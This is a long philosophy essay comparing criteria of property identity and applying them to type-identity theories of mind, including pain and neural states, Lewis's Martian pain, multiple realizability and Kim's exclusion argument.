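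A better argument is that one property concerns sides and the other concerns angles, and a side isn't an angle. A defender of the criterion can reply that we have described one shape in two ways, just as people in Oxford may call a road "the Cambridge road" while people in Cambridge call it "the Oxford road". I doubt that intuitions about triangles can settle this.

The criterion also identifies the property of being in pain with the property of being in pain and either tall or not tall. Many people find this odd, because pain seems to have nothing to do with height. Bacon and Dorr accept such identities, arguing that their theory is simple and settles many questions, whereas their opponents have offered counterexamples without a comparably systematic theory that predicts them. That is a good reason to accept identities that follow from logic alone. It is a weaker reason to identify a triangle's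 having three sides with its having three angles, because "side" and "angle" aren't logical terms.

### The same meaning

Someone who wants to distinguish triangularity from trilaterality might look to meaning:

P = Q if and only if the predicates "is P" and "is Q" have the same meaning.

This criterion correctly counts being a lawyer and being an attorney as one property. It also distinguishes being triangular from being trilateral, since the first is defined by angles and the second by sides.

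This criterion fails for identities that had to be discovered. Dorr (2016), in *To Be F Is To Be G*, gives the example that being a hydrogen atom is being an atom with a single proton in its nucleus. A chemist in 1800 could understand the word "hydrogen" without having heard of protons. The same goes for temperature and kinetic energy. The criterion therefore rules out the identities that identity theorists have used as their model.

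On George Bealer's version, which doesn't depend on words, properties are the same if they have the same analysis, meaning roughly that they result from the same simple properties by the same logical operations. This leads to the paradox of analysis. Being a circle, for example, is being a set of points in a plane at the same distance from a centre. That statement is informative, which is puzzling if it only identifies a property with itself. Bealer replies that "being a circle" can stand for two properties, a simple one and a complex one, and that only the complex one is identical to the analysis. It is hard to believe that a plate has both. Francesco Orilia avoids this problem by denying that the "is" in an analysis expresses identity.

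Sameness of meaning is a more promising test for concepts than for properties. Someone who knows no physics can have the concept of heat without the concept of molecular kinetic energy. *Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity* notes that philosophers generally take this to show that there are two concepts, but not that there are two properties.

### The same causal powers

If we want to know whether two words stand for one property, we could ask what things can do because they have it:

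P = Q if and only if P and Q contribute the same causal powers to the things that have them.

Peter Achinstein proposed a causal criterion in 1974, and Shoemaker gave the best-known version in 1980. According to Gjelsvik, Shoemaker thinks a property is the one it is because of what it can add to the causal powers of the things that have it. This includes what it enables things to do in combination with their other properties. For example, being knife-shaped doesn't by itself give something the power to cut wood, but it does if the thing is also made of steel.

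Temperature is the best case for this criterion. The motion of a gas's molecules enables it to affect a thermometer in every way that its temperature does. The criterion also easily distinguishes having a heart from having kidneys, since having kidneys doesn't enable a creature to pump blood.

According to an argument Gjelsvik reports, if the criterion were wrong, two properties could contribute exactly the same powers, and nobody could ever tell which of them a thing had. A thing could even lose one and gain the other while every instrument gave the same reading. Gjelsvik objects that this kind of argument assumes that there can be no undetectable differences, which few philosophers now accept. I think the argument still gives us a reason not to believe in such properties, though it doesn't show that they are impossible.

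Sober argued that even logically equivalent predicates, such as "triangular" and "trilateral", might pick out different properties. A machine might run a sensor around the edge of a metal plate, count the sides and ring a bell if there are three. The bell seems to ring because the plate is trilateral, not because it is triangular, but every triangular plate would ring it too. If a property contributes every power that its instances must have, being triangular and being trilateral contribute the same powers, but perhaps they don't if a property contributes only the powers that things have *because of* it. On the second view, we have to know whether the plate rings the bell because it is triangular, and we can't know that without knowing whether being triangular is the same property as being trilateral.

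This is one example of a more general threat of circularity. Powers seem to be properties themselves, so we need to know when two powers are the same. The natural answer is that they are the same if they have the same effects in the same circumstances. But on Kim's account, effects are individuated by the properties involved in them. Suppose that having P only enables a thing to make its neighbours R, and having R only enables it to make its neighbours P. Suppose that Q and S are related in the same way. Then:

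P = Q if and only if R = S

R = S if and only if P = Q

We can consistently say that both identities are true or that both are false. Davidson's criterion for events had the same problem with Ana's pain and her wince. According to Gjelsvik, Kim rejected the causal criterion as a viciously circular way to individuate the events that causation relates. Shoemaker accepts that we have to understand causation, properties and events together. Gjelsvik replies that a large circle can be as vicious as a small one.

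The criterion is still useful despite the circle. Suppose we also learn that R makes things glow and S doesn't. Then R and S are different, so P and Q are too. We can use the criterion to work out some identities if we already know about others, but not to explain from scratch what it is for properties to be identical.

### The bolt and the bridge

We also need to decide how finely to distinguish causal contributions. Gozzano's bolt gave way suddenly and brought down a bridge. Perhaps the other bolts could have taken the load if it had given way slowly. "The bridge collapsed because the bolt gave way" would then leave out the suddenness that mattered, and might be false as an explanation. If properties that differ in whether they explain the collapse also differ in their causal powers, then giving way and giving way suddenly are two properties.

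Some bolts give way slowly, so even the first criterion distinguishes giving way from giving way suddenly. That distinction alone is harmless. But an engineer might find that the suddenness mattered only because the bridge was carrying a heavy lorry and the steel was cold. Giving way suddenly under a heavy load, and doing so in the cold, would then be further properties. We could keep adding details with no obvious place to stop, and on Kim's view each new property gives us another event in the same bolt at the same time.

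Gozzano denies that giving way suddenly is related to giving way as scarlet is to red. Scarlet is a shade only of red, but many kinds of events can be sudden. This is part of his case for treating suddenness as a property of the event rather than of the bolt. Treating it this way reduces the number of events, but not really the number of properties, since it only moves "sudden" from the bolt to its giving way. If every factor that matters to some explanation requires its own property, there will be a great many properties.

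### Sparse and abundant properties

Perhaps we have been using "property" for two kinds of thing. Bealer and Lewis both drew such a distinction in the early 1980s. On the *sparse* conception, properties make things objectively alike and give them their causal powers, and we need science to discover what they are. Having negative charge is an example. On the *abundant* conception, there is a property for every meaningful predicate, however strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being negatively charged or disliked by Socrates. An electron and a person Socrates disliked both have this property, but that doesn't make them alike.

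The distinction between sparse and abundant properties explains some of the disagreement about criteria. The causal criterion suits sparse properties, while something closer to sameness of meaning suits abundant ones, which philosophers mostly use in theories of language and thought. Orilia accepts both kinds and applies the distinction to scientific identities, holding that temperature and mean kinetic energy are two concepts that correspond to one quality.

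The distinction between sparse and abundant properties leaves open whether being in pain is a sparse property. On David Armstrong's early view, properties exist only if microphysics requires them, so pain would be unlikely to qualify. Jonathan Schaffer also accepts sparse properties that we need at other levels of scientific explanation, including psychology, so pain could be sparse without belonging to particle physics. Kim's restriction on constitutive properties seems to limit them to fairly sparse ones, but it also allows properties from common sense.

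### Identities that science discovers

For a simple gas, physicists relate the absolute temperature T to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules as they move from place to place:

mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, the mean kinetic energy is 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "temperature". But an equation could hold between two quantities that always go together, so why think there is only one?

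In 1970, Putnam, in *On properties*, tried to give a criterion for scientific properties without using any notion that Quine rejected, even "cause" or "law of nature". Gjelsvik sets out the proposal, which we can put in three steps:

1. Start with the fundamental magnitudes of physics, such as distance.
2. Suppose we can define P and Q from these magnitudes with only logic and mathematics. Then P = Q if and only if it is a truth of logic or mathematics that they have the same instances.
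3. For other properties, find true "bridge laws" of the form "a thing has P if and only if it has P*", where P* is a property we can define as in step 2. We then compare the definitions.

Kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, so step 2 covers it, and the equation above provides the bridge law for temperature. By this criterion, temperature and kinetic energy are the same property. Being triangular and being trilateral are also the same property, because it is a mathematical truth that any figure with one has the other.

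I think the third step is the weak one. Suppose all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, and we could define having kidneys in physical terms. Then "a creature has a heart if and only if it satisfies the physical definition of having kidneys" would be true. If any true biconditional can serve as a bridge law, it follows that having a heart is having kidneys. To avoid this, we need bridge laws that state what having a heart *is*, but that is what we were trying to find out. Gjelsvik's own worry is that Putnam's hopes for reduction are too strong, since Putnam expected science eventually to drop any terms it couldn't reduce to physics.

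*Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity* raises a different doubt. It accepts that scientists discovered that water is H₂O, but argues that heat is harder because it is a property and not a kind of stuff. The usual argument goes:

1. To be hot is to have the property, whatever it is, that underlies the ways hot things behave.
2. That property is molecular kinetic energy.
3. So heat is molecular kinetic energy.

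We can call someone "Portia-favoured" if they have the quality that Portia, in *The Merchant of Venice*, favours most. That quality is mercy. But being Portia-favoured isn't the same property as being merciful, because Portia might have favoured thrift most, and someone could then have been merciful without being Portia-favoured. The argument about heat might fail in the same way.

We can try to repair the argument by reading its first premise as about the very property that actually underlies thermal behaviour. The paper considers this reading, but objects that a parallel argument would show that the *concept* of heat is the concept of molecular kinetic energy, which is false. I don't find this objection convincing, because concepts don't make mercury expand. But the example does show that "being hot" could mean either having some property or other that plays a certain causal role, or having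 the particular property that actually plays it. Learning that molecular motion plays the role doesn't tell us which we meant.

If the temperature of a gas just is its mean kinetic energy, no gas could have had one without the other. But the laws of nature might have been different, and some philosophers have called this a "contingent identity". Dorr instead holds that any claim of the form "To be F is to be G" is necessary if true and impossible if false.

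The identity is also limited to gases, or at least to matter made of particles. An oven with all the air pumped out is still full of radiation and can have a temperature, though there are no molecules in it. Bacon and Dorr ask instead whether being hot is a matter of how entropy changes with energy. Physicists do define temperature in this way:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

where S is entropy, E is energy, and we hold things like volume fixed. This covers the oven as well as the gas, so it is a better candidate for temperature in general.

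### When to be F just is to be G

Dorr asks the question without talking about properties as things. Where we would normally say "The property of being a vixen is the property of being a female fox", Dorr says "To be a vixen is to be a female fox", and writes F ≡ G for claims of this form. The difference is more than stylistic, since "I hope to be an astronaut" makes sense and "I hope the property of being an astronaut" doesn't. Someone like Quine, who doesn't believe in properties, could accept that to be a vixen is to be a female fox.

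This sort of identity obeys the usual rules. It holds in both directions, so to be a female fox is also to be a vixen, and what is true of one is true of the other. Dorr defends a principle that looks like a criterion:

F ≡ G if and only if ∀Z(Z(F) ↔ Z(G))

where Z stands for anything that can hold of ways for things to be. This is very plausible, but one of the things that holds of F is being the same as F. To check whether this also holds of G, we would need to know whether F ≡ G already.

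Skiba, in *Higher-Order Metaphysics*, describes three more informative approaches. One accepts the earlier criterion of having the same instances in every possible case. Another, due to Fabrice Correia, uses grounding:

F and G are the same property if and only if replacing "F" with "G" in statements of the form "this is the case because that is" never changes whether they are true.

Being in pain necessarily goes together with being either in pain or both tall and not tall. But Ana has the second property because she has the first, and not vice versa, so the two properties are different.

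Dorr's own proposal bans circular identifications, in which to be F is to be something more complex that contains F, unless everything else in it is purely logical. So "to be in pain is to be not not in pain" can be true. But "to be in pain is to be in pain or in pain" is false, because the second "in pain" isn't purely logical. This result is surprising, and someone might prefer to allow a few harmless circles.

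The Russell-Myhill paradox limits how closely properties can mirror the structure of sentences. *Definition by proxy* (2025) offers an account of definition that avoids the paradox but still distinguishes anything that differs in syntactic structure.

The grounding approach raises a problem for scientific identities. We naturally say that a gas is at 300 kelvin because its molecules have a certain mean kinetic energy. But if being at 300 kelvin just is having that mean kinetic energy, substituting one for the other gives "The gas has this mean kinetic energy because it has this mean kinetic energy", which is false. Dorr discusses the same problem with "Every vixen is a vixen because it is a female fox". He thinks that someone who identifies being a vixen with being a female fox should reject this sentence, if "because" is about the world and not about our words or our understanding. That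 seems right to me. But then we can't both identify temperature with mean kinetic energy and say that the kinetic energy makes the gas hot, if "makes" is also about the world in this way.

### The four pairs

In the table, we assume that all actual creatures with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa. The temperature column covers only simple gases. "Undecided" can mean that we lack some fact or that the criterion is unclear.

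| P = Q if and only if they have … | Heart and kidneys | Triangular and trilateral | Temperature of a gas and mean kinetic energy | Pain and neural property N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same instances | same | same | same | undecided |
| the same instances in every possible case | different | same | undecided | undecided |
| predicates with the same meaning | different | different | different | different |
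| the same causal powers | different | undecided | same | undecided |
| equivalent physical definitions (Putnam) | undecided | same | same | undecided |
| the same role in grounding | different | undecided | undecided | undecided |

No pair gets the same verdict under every criterion. For pain and N, only sameness of meaning gives a definite answer, and we have good reason to distrust that criterion, because it also counts temperature and kinetic energy as different properties. We don't even know whether pain and N have the same instances, since an octopus, for example, might be in pain without having N.

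### Can we know an identity without a criterion?

We often establish identities without a general criterion for them. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus without first agreeing on a criterion of identity for planets. Bacon and Dorr think that questions such as whether being hot is a matter of entropy belong to particular fields of science or philosophy. But we need a general theory for questions like whether being hot is the same property as being not not hot, because no experiment would help answer them.

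It is usually easier to show that properties are different than that they are the same. A single creature with a heart and no kidneys would show that having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. To show that properties are the same, we have to rule out that they are distinct but always occur together, and we can do this by appealing to explanation. If temperature and kinetic energy are one property of a gas, we don't have to explain why they always occur together, as we would if they were two. Dorr calls identities excellent stopping places for explanation. This gives us a reason to believe in an identity even if we have no general condition for when properties are the same.

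This works less well for pain. Suppose we found that every creature in pain has N, that nothing else does, and that N has all the effects we attribute to pain. An identity theorist would say that pain and N are one property, and that this is why they always occur together. A dualist could accept the same findings and say that a law of nature connects two properties. The identity theorist's explanation is simpler, but it works only if pain and N *could* be one property, and the dualist thinks that what we know about pain rules this out. More correlations wouldn't settle the matter. To make progress, we need to know whether having the same causal powers would be enough to make pain and N one property, but we don't need a criterion that covers all properties.

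## How the criterion of property identity bears on reduction

People who agree about every correlation between pain and the neural property N can still disagree about whether being in pain is having N. Often this is because they use different, unstated criteria of property identity.

### Correlation and identity

The psychologist Edwin Boring identified mental events with brain events in 1933. *Identity Theories*, a survey Place wrote decades later, quotes his reason: "a perfect correlation is identity". Boring meant that two events that always occur at the same time and place are the same event. He thought nobody could yet compare the places of mental and physical events, so he relied on their times.

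Applied to properties, Boring's principle is the criterion of having the same instances. The example of hearts and kidneys shows that this isn't enough.

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, thought that even the word "correlation" was misleading, because "You cannot correlate something with itself." A detective can correlate footprints with Bill Sikes the burglar, but not Bill Sikes with Bill Sikes. If we say that pain is correlated with N, we have already counted them as two things. It is safer to say that people report pain when scans show N, and then ask whether the reports and the scans are about the same thing.

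Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), proposed a test for when correlated observations are of the same event. According to Place, we identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because that motion directly explains why people report a flash. The tides are correlated with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases, because the moon affects what someone measuring the tide writes down only through its effect on the water. By this test, if processes in Ana's brain explain why she says that her tooth hurts, we can identify her pain with those processes.

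This test doesn't rule out epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause pains but pains have no physical effects. An epiphenomenalist can agree that N explains everything Ana says about her tooth and add that N also produces a separate pain. To rule this out, we have to assume that Ana's pain itself helps to cause her reports, and no scan could confirm that assumption about the causal powers of pain.

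In 1966 Kim asked what evidence could favour identity over lawful correlation. Smart had already argued that no experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, though experiments can show that pain depends on the brain and not the liver. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No fossil could refute Gosse, but he had to accept millions of facts about fossils without explanation. Smart thought epiphenomenalists similarly have to accept unexplained laws that connect sensations to arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons. He could not believe that basic laws of nature could be about anything so complicated.

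Smart recognized that simplicity can support an identity only if nothing else rules it out. He discussed eight objections to his theory and was least confident about his answer to one that he thought he had first heard from the philosopher Max Black.

### Max Black's objection

People could know Venus as the Morning Star without knowing that it was the Evening Star, because the planet has two properties: it appears in the morning and it appears in the evening. If Ana's pain is a brain process, she knows it by how it feels and a neurologist knows it by a scan. It seems that this one process must also have two properties, and that the one Ana relies on isn't physical. We can put the objection in steps:

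1. Suppose that being in pain is having N, and that scientists had to discover this.
2. Then people can think of this one property in two ways, as pain and as N.
3. If people can think of one thing in two ways, it must have two properties, one for each way.
4. The property by which Ana thinks of pain is a mental one, the way pain feels.
5. So even if being in pain is having N, there is a further mental property that we haven't shown to be physical.

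A physicalist might say that this further property is physical too. But Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, explains that this would be another discovery, so by step 3 it would require yet another pair of properties, and so on without end.

Smart replied that we don't need a special mental property to report our sensations. When someone reports an orange after-image, they mean roughly that something is going on in them which is like what goes on when they really see an orange. They leave open what sort of thing it is. Similarly, we can truly say "Someone is in the room" when the doctor is there, even if we have never heard of doctors. Smart saw that his reply works only if we can notice that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he wasn't sure we can. According to *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties*, he gave up the identity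 theory for a time because he had difficulty answering this objection, though he remained a materialist.

Block instead thinks that no further property is needed, because Ana can use a feeling of pain, or a faint image of one, as a sample in her thinking. The property by which she thinks of pain is then the feeling itself. If the feeling is N, she and the neurologist have two concepts of one property, and there is no regress.

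Block also describes an English speaker who learns the French word "chat" twice from the same forgetful teacher. The student believes there are two words for two kinds of animal, although both mean "cat" and he associates the same description with each. He would learn something new if told that the animals are the same. Block thinks there is no correct answer to whether the student thinks of cats by means of one property or two, but Black's objection requires two.

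Step 3 resembles the criterion of sameness of meaning. It allows "pain" and "N" to stand for one property despite their different meanings, but requires every such difference in meaning to come with a difference in properties somewhere else. Without an argument for that requirement, the objection fails. But Block's reply shows only that pain *could* be N. A dualist can accept everything he says about concepts and still think that the feeling Ana uses as a sample isn't physical.

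### The argument from multiple realizability

Other opponents of type identity argue that too many different creatures can be in pain:

1. If being in pain is a physical property P, then everything in pain has P, and everything with P is in pain.
2. Humans, octopuses and perhaps creatures quite unlike either can be in pain.
3. No single physical property is one that all these creatures have when they are in pain and that nothing has otherwise.
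4. So being in pain isn't a physical property.

Step 1 follows from the indiscernibility of identicals, which everyone in this dispute accepts, so it doesn't require a full criterion of property identity. Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, presents step 3 as the empirical claim that humans, molluscs and crustaceans differ so much that a single physical state is extremely unlikely to accompany pain in all of them. If property identities are necessary, as Dorr thinks, a merely possible creature would be as good a counterexample as an octopus. We would then need some reason to think that the creature is possible, but we wouldn't need to learn more about octopuses.

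Whether step 3 is true may depend on what counts as a "single" physical property. Suppose that Ana has N when she is in pain and an octopus has a different property, O. Both then have the property of having N *or* O. If this is a single physical property, as it is on the abundant conception of properties, step 3 may be false. We can use "or" to join all the physical properties that would be enough for pain into one long disjunctive property. If nothing could be in pain without having at least one of them, then being in pain and having the disjunctive property have the same instances in every possible case, so by the criterion they are the same property. *Mental Properties* mentions a possible counterexample, a being that feels pain but has no body.

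The causal criterion doesn't support the disjunctive property. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) compares treating such properties as causes to saying that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. If the meat was fried in Footscray, the frying cooked it. Similarly, if N made Ana wince, we shouldn't also count the property of having N or O as a cause. So philosophers who reject the disjunctive answer may be using a causal criterion, and those who accept it a criterion about possible instances.

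Kim suggests a different answer. If there were no lawful connection between pain and N in humans, it would be hard to see what it means to say that N *realizes* pain in humans. He therefore thinks that the argument from multiple realizability presupposes laws like these:

- A human is in pain at a time if and only if he or she has N at that time.
- A mollusc is in pain at a time if and only if it has O at that time.

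This makes a separate reduction possible for each species, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that multiple realizability prevents psychology from being reduced to neuroscience. But so far we have only replaced one correlation with several. A dualist could accept all of these laws, so we still need a reason to say that pain in humans *is* N.

Pain might also vary physically within one species, or it might only appear to because we describe the brain in too much detail. Lewis imagines two calculators of the same design that store a carried number in either of two registers, depending on the position of a switch. When both carry 17, one stores it in register A and the other in register B. Lewis recommends saying that both are in the same state, that of having 17 in whichever register the switch selects, rather than that different physical states do the same job in the two machines.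 If brains differ only in this way, a single physical description of pain might cover all of them, even though different neurons are active in each.

### Pain in humans and Martians

Lewis had a more direct argument for identity, which he first gave in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). He thought that pain is, by definition, the state with a certain causal role. Roughly, injuries typically cause it, and it typically causes people to wince, to believe that they are in pain and to try to make it stop. The argument is then short:

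1. Pain is the state that fills this role.
2. N is the state that fills this role.
3. So pain is N.

His model was a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that results from setting the combination and lets the lock open with a gentle pull. Suppose we find a row of slotted discs inside. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked *is* having the slots in line, and we don't need an extra law to connect the two.

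This gives an answer to Kim's question about evidence. If pain is by definition the state that fills the role, evidence that N fills it is evidence that pain is N. Lewis therefore didn't have to appeal to simplicity, but he had to assume that pain has effects, which an epiphenomenalist denies, and that a state's causal role makes it pain. Anyone who thinks a state could have all these causes and effects without hurting will reject the first step.

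Now consider a Martian of the sort Lewis made famous. When it is in pain, cavities in its feet inflate. Injuries cause the inflation, and the inflation makes the Martian groan and pull away. Lewis would say:

- Pain in humans = N.
- Pain in Martians = the inflation of foot cavities.

This doesn't imply that N is the inflation of foot cavities. "The capital" refers to Paris when we discuss France and to Rome when we discuss Italy, but Paris isn't Rome. Similarly, on Lewis's view, "pain" refers to different states when we discuss different kinds of creatures.

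*Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) says the Martian is a problem for anyone who identifies pain with whatever state fills the role in us. It says "mad pain", which has quite different causes and effects from ordinary pain, is a problem for anyone who thinks being in pain is just being in a state that fills the role. Lewis's view allows both Martian pain and mad pain. A madman might have N when he exercises and respond by doing arithmetic, but he is still in pain because N is the state that fills the role in most humans.

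Ana and the Martian seem to have something in common, because both are in pain. Lewis agrees, but distinguishes two properties:

| | Ana | The Martian |
|---|---|---|
| The property that fills the role of pain | N | inflated foot cavities |
| The role property: being in whatever state fills that role for one's own kind | has it | has it |

Lewis gave a simpler example in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*. Blue was the colour of his socks, but being blue isn't the same property as being the colour of his socks. If he had worn red socks, a clear sky would still have been blue but would not have been the colour of his socks.

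Lewis accepts that "being in pain" can refer to the role property that Ana and the Martian share. But he denies that the role property is pain, because N makes Ana wince, and if we said that the role property also made her wince, we would be counting the same cause twice. Some functionalists instead call the role property "pain" and say that N realizes it. Lewis thinks they have picked out the right properties but misnamed them.

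The choice of names affects whether we call Lewis's view a type identity theory. He says it is. Many people can have N at many times, so "Pain in humans is N" identifies one type with another. He therefore thinks that philosophers who retreated to token identity because of multiple realizability had no need to.

*Is Lewis's identity theory a type-type identity theory?* (Pruss 2021) argues that it isn't. Pruss takes the mental type to be the property of filling a certain causal role, and asks whether that property is a physical type. He argues that a type isn't physical just because everything that belongs to it happens to be physical. By that standard, being a ghost or a pig would be a physical type, since pigs are physical and there are no ghosts. If a physical type is one to which only physical things could belong, filling the role doesn't qualify, because Lewis allows that non-physical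 states might have filled it. Pruss also considers counting a type as physical if we can express it in the terms of natural science, but objects that "cause of spacetime" would then express a physical type even if a non-physical being had caused spacetime.

Both are right about the properties they have in mind. N is physical, while the role property may not be. But we defined type identity in terms of the condition that Ana, Ben and perhaps an octopus share when they are in pain. Lewis doesn't identify that condition with N, so he hasn't established type identity as we defined it.

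Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denies that he is ignoring how pain feels, because he holds that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. This makes the shared property harder to set aside. If N feels painful in Ana and inflated cavities feel painful in the Martian, the two states share the property of feeling painful. Their physical details differ, so on Lewis's view they must share it because of their roles.

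Lewis asks us to remember a severe pain and imagine that a different state had filled its role, with everything else as similar as possible. He says we couldn't have told the difference without a laborious investigation, so the other state would also have been pain. Kripke would say that the other state was pain only if it hurt. The thought experiment doesn't settle which of them is right, because a state that fills the role of pain would make us believe we were in pain whether or not it hurt.

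### Bridge laws

So far we have treated reduction as a matter of identifying properties. Ernest Nagel gave a different account in 1961, on which we reduce one theory to another by deriving its laws from the laws of the other. If the two theories use different terms, we need bridge laws to connect them. For a simple gas of n molecules with pressure p and volume V, the derivation goes:

1. pV = (2/3) × n × mean kinetic energy (from mechanics)
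2. mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT (the bridge law)
3. So pV = nkT (the gas law)

This derivation requires the values on the two sides of the bridge law to match, but it doesn't require temperature to *be* mean kinetic energy. It would work just as well if temperature were a separate quantity that a law of nature connected to the motion of molecules.

We can do the same with pain. Suppose everyone with N winces, and it is a law that people are in pain if and only if they have N. Then everyone in pain winces. A dualist can accept this derivation, and so could accept a complete reduction of psychology in Nagel's sense and still believe that pain isn't physical.

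Whether reduction requires identities depends on what we want from it. Nagel's account is enough if we want to derive the laws of psychology from those of neuroscience, but not if we want to show that pain is nothing over and above what happens in the brain. A bridge law between two distinct properties doesn't explain why having the neural property goes with being in pain. Smart called sensations connected to the brain only by such laws "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from Herbert Feigl.

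Multiple realizability also makes bridge laws harder to find. Fodor doubted that a statement such as "Something is in pain if and only if it has N or O or …" could be a law when the properties on the list have little in common. Kim avoids this problem by giving each species its own bridge law, with one for humans and another for molluscs. But even with these laws, Nagel's kind of reduction doesn't identify mental properties with physical ones.

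### The exclusion argument

Kim came to think that physicalists who reject reduction can't explain how pains cause anything. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, examine the version he published in 2005. It uses five claims, which Kim thinks can't all be true:

- *Irreducibility.* No mental property is a physical property.
- *Supervenience.* Anything with a mental property has some physical property that guarantees it.
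- *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- *Exclusion.* No event has two sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it.
- *Causal efficacy.* Mental events sometimes cause other events.

Suppose Ana's pain (m), an instance of being in pain (M), causes a movement (e) of her arm towards the aspirin.

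1. m causes e.
2. By Closure, e also has a physical cause at the same time. Call it p, an instance of some physical property P.
3. m and p don't overdetermine e. They aren't like two stones that happen to hit a window together.
4. By Irreducibility, M isn't P.
5. So by Exclusion, m doesn't cause e, which contradicts step 1.

Kim uses Supervenience to address cases where Ana's pain causes another mental event, such as fear. He says her pain can cause the fear only by causing the physical state that guarantees it, and the same problem then arises for that physical effect.

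Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that step 5 doesn't follow. Exclusion is about events, so to apply it we need to know that m and p are different *events*. We know from step 4 only that M and P are different *properties*. Kim makes this easy to miss by using the same letters for properties and their instances.

Without the missing assumption, we can derive almost the opposite conclusion. By steps 1 and 2, m and p both cause e at the same time, and by step 3 they don't overdetermine it. Exclusion then implies that m *is* p. This is an argument for token identity, and unlike Davidson's it doesn't require strict laws.

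Kim can fill the gap with his identity condition for events. But the classic form of non-reductive physicalism accepts token identity without type identity, and Kim's condition makes that position false even without any premise about causation. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim begs the question against non-reductive physicalism.

They also argue that the identity condition fits badly with Exclusion. Brutus killed Caesar, and in doing so murdered him. Killing and murdering are different relations, so the identity condition implies that there were two events. Both caused Calpurnia's grief at the same time. But they weren't independent causes, because the murder couldn't have occurred without the killing, so they didn't overdetermine her grief. Exclusion then implies that they were one event.

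Kim could answer that killing and murdering aren't both constitutive properties. But the exclusion argument would then need a reason to think that being in pain and P *are* both constitutive. According to Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, Kim himself suggested in 1993 that the multiple realizability of mental properties might force him to stop counting them as constitutive.

Kim hints at another version, about the properties *in virtue of* which an event has its effects. Even if m is p, it might move Ana's arm only in virtue of being an instance of P. We might assume that an event can't have an effect in virtue of two different properties unless the effect is overdetermined. But then, if Brutus's act grieved Calpurnia in virtue of being a murder, it couldn't also have done so in virtue of being a killing, and there is no reason to accept that. We could limit the assumption to independent properties,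 but then it wouldn't apply to being in pain and P if P is the physical property that guarantees the pain.

The reply about event identity seems right, but only people who accept token identity can use it. Someone who thinks, like Boyd, that neural activity constitutes Ana's pain agrees that m and p are two events. They have to say that such closely related events don't compete as causes, and the example of the killing and the murder gives them some support. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri acknowledge that they haven't given a positive account of how mental properties help to cause anything.

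### One pain and three criteria

Suppose that Ana is in pain at noon and has N at noon, and that we know the following:

- Every creature that is ever in pain has N at the time, and every creature with N is in pain.
- N makes Ana wince and reach for an aspirin, and has every other effect that we attribute to her pain. N also lights a lamp on a scanner.
- There are no Martians, but there could have been some that were in pain when their feet inflated and never had N.

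If properties with the same instances are identical, being in pain is having N. This gives us a reduction, and Ana's pain is her having N on either Kim's or the Macdonalds' account of tokens. But then nothing could have been in pain without having N. So anyone who accepts this criterion must say either that the Martians are impossible or that they would only have had some other state that deserved the name "pain".

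If properties are identical only when they have the same instances in every possible case, the Martian example shows that being in pain and having N are different properties. It doesn't follow that Ana's pain and her having N are different tokens, though they are on Kim's account. The Macdonalds could say that they are the same token, but this criterion gives us no reason to agree.

If properties are identical exactly when they contribute the same causal powers, N and being in pain are two properties. N contributes the power to light the lamp, and being in pain doesn't, since the Martians would have been in pain without lighting it. N also contributes every power that being in pain does. On Kim's account there are again two tokens. But scarlet likewise contributes every power that red does and more, so the Macdonalds have some reason to say that Ana has one token of both properties, which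 would be token identity without reduction.

If we ignored the lamp and counted only the powers that belong to the causal role of pain, being in pain and having N would be the same property. But having N would also be the same property as having inflated feet, because inflated feet would give a Martian all of those powers.

| P = Q if and only if they have … | Is being in pain having N? | Ana's pain and her having N, on Kim's account | The same, on the Macdonalds' account |
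|---|---|---|---|
| the same instances | yes | one token, with reduction | one token, with reduction |
| the same instances in every possible case | no | distinct tokens | undecided |
| the same causal powers | no | distinct tokens | token identity only |

If a biologist then found an octopus that was in pain without N, the answers in the first row would change to those in the second, and the other two rows would stay the same.
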